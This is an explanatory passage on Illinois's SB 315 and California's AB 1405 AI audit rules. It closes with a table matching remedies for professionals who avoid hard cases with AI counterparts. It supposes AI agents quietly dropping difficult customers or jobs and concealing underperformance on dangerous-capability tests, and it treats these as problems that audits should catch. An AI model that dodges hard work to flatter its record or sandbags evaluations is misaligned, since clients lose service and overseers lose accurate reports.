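Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028 it will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year, making Illinois the first state with such a rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the section on "frontier AI frameworks" (DLA Piper, 2026). In the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, these frameworks are a developer's procedures for managing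 catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident.

An agent that drops difficult customers or repair jobs falls well outside this definition. The audit might cover a model's concealed underperformance on a test for dangerous abilities, because the developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses those abilities. The engrossed bill does have some useful rules for auditors. They get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer can't make their payment depend on the result.

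The same bill contains a requirement a little like a licence. From 2027, a large developer can't operate an advanced model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirement applies to the company and doesn't depend on how many hard cases its models take.

California chose to regulate AI auditors through a bill whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state, which can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. This is ordinary professional discipline, applied to people and firms that can foresee losing their registration. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law, but AB 1405 doesn't itself require any company to have one. The governor signed it together with SB 813, which, according to CIO Dive, sets out how outside organisations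 can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

None of these laws requires a company to log refusals or justify the cases it turns away. If a later law did, auditors registered under AB 1405 could check compliance. Their reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence, so an auditor who received only accepted cases would have to say so. Until then, clients who wanted such audits would have to write them into their contracts.

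| Remedy | What it depends on with people | AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk adjustment | The scorer knows as much about difficulty as the professional | Baselines from repeated attempts or from results without help | Transfers in part |
| Random assignment | Someone can assign cases and prevent quiet withdrawals | Fixed training prompts and a random share of live cases | Transfers |
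| Extra pay for hard cases | The professional can't inflate difficulty | Higher rewards based on an independent measure of difficulty | Transfers in part |
| Duty to accept | A regulator can check the reasons for refusing | Required first steps, accepted hand-offs and replayed refusals | Transfers in part |
| Licences and discipline | The professional foresees a loss | Retraining or withdrawal of the model, and contractual liability for the company | Needs a substitute |
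| Reputation | Clients can see which cases a professional turned away | Independently counted coverage, published with success rates | Needs a substitute |
| Professional conscience | The professional cares about clients when nobody is watching | Written norms, training and tests of compliance | Transfers in part |
| Outside audit | The auditor is independent and sees the refused cases | Audits of complete case logs, which the Illinois and California laws don't require | Transfers in part |
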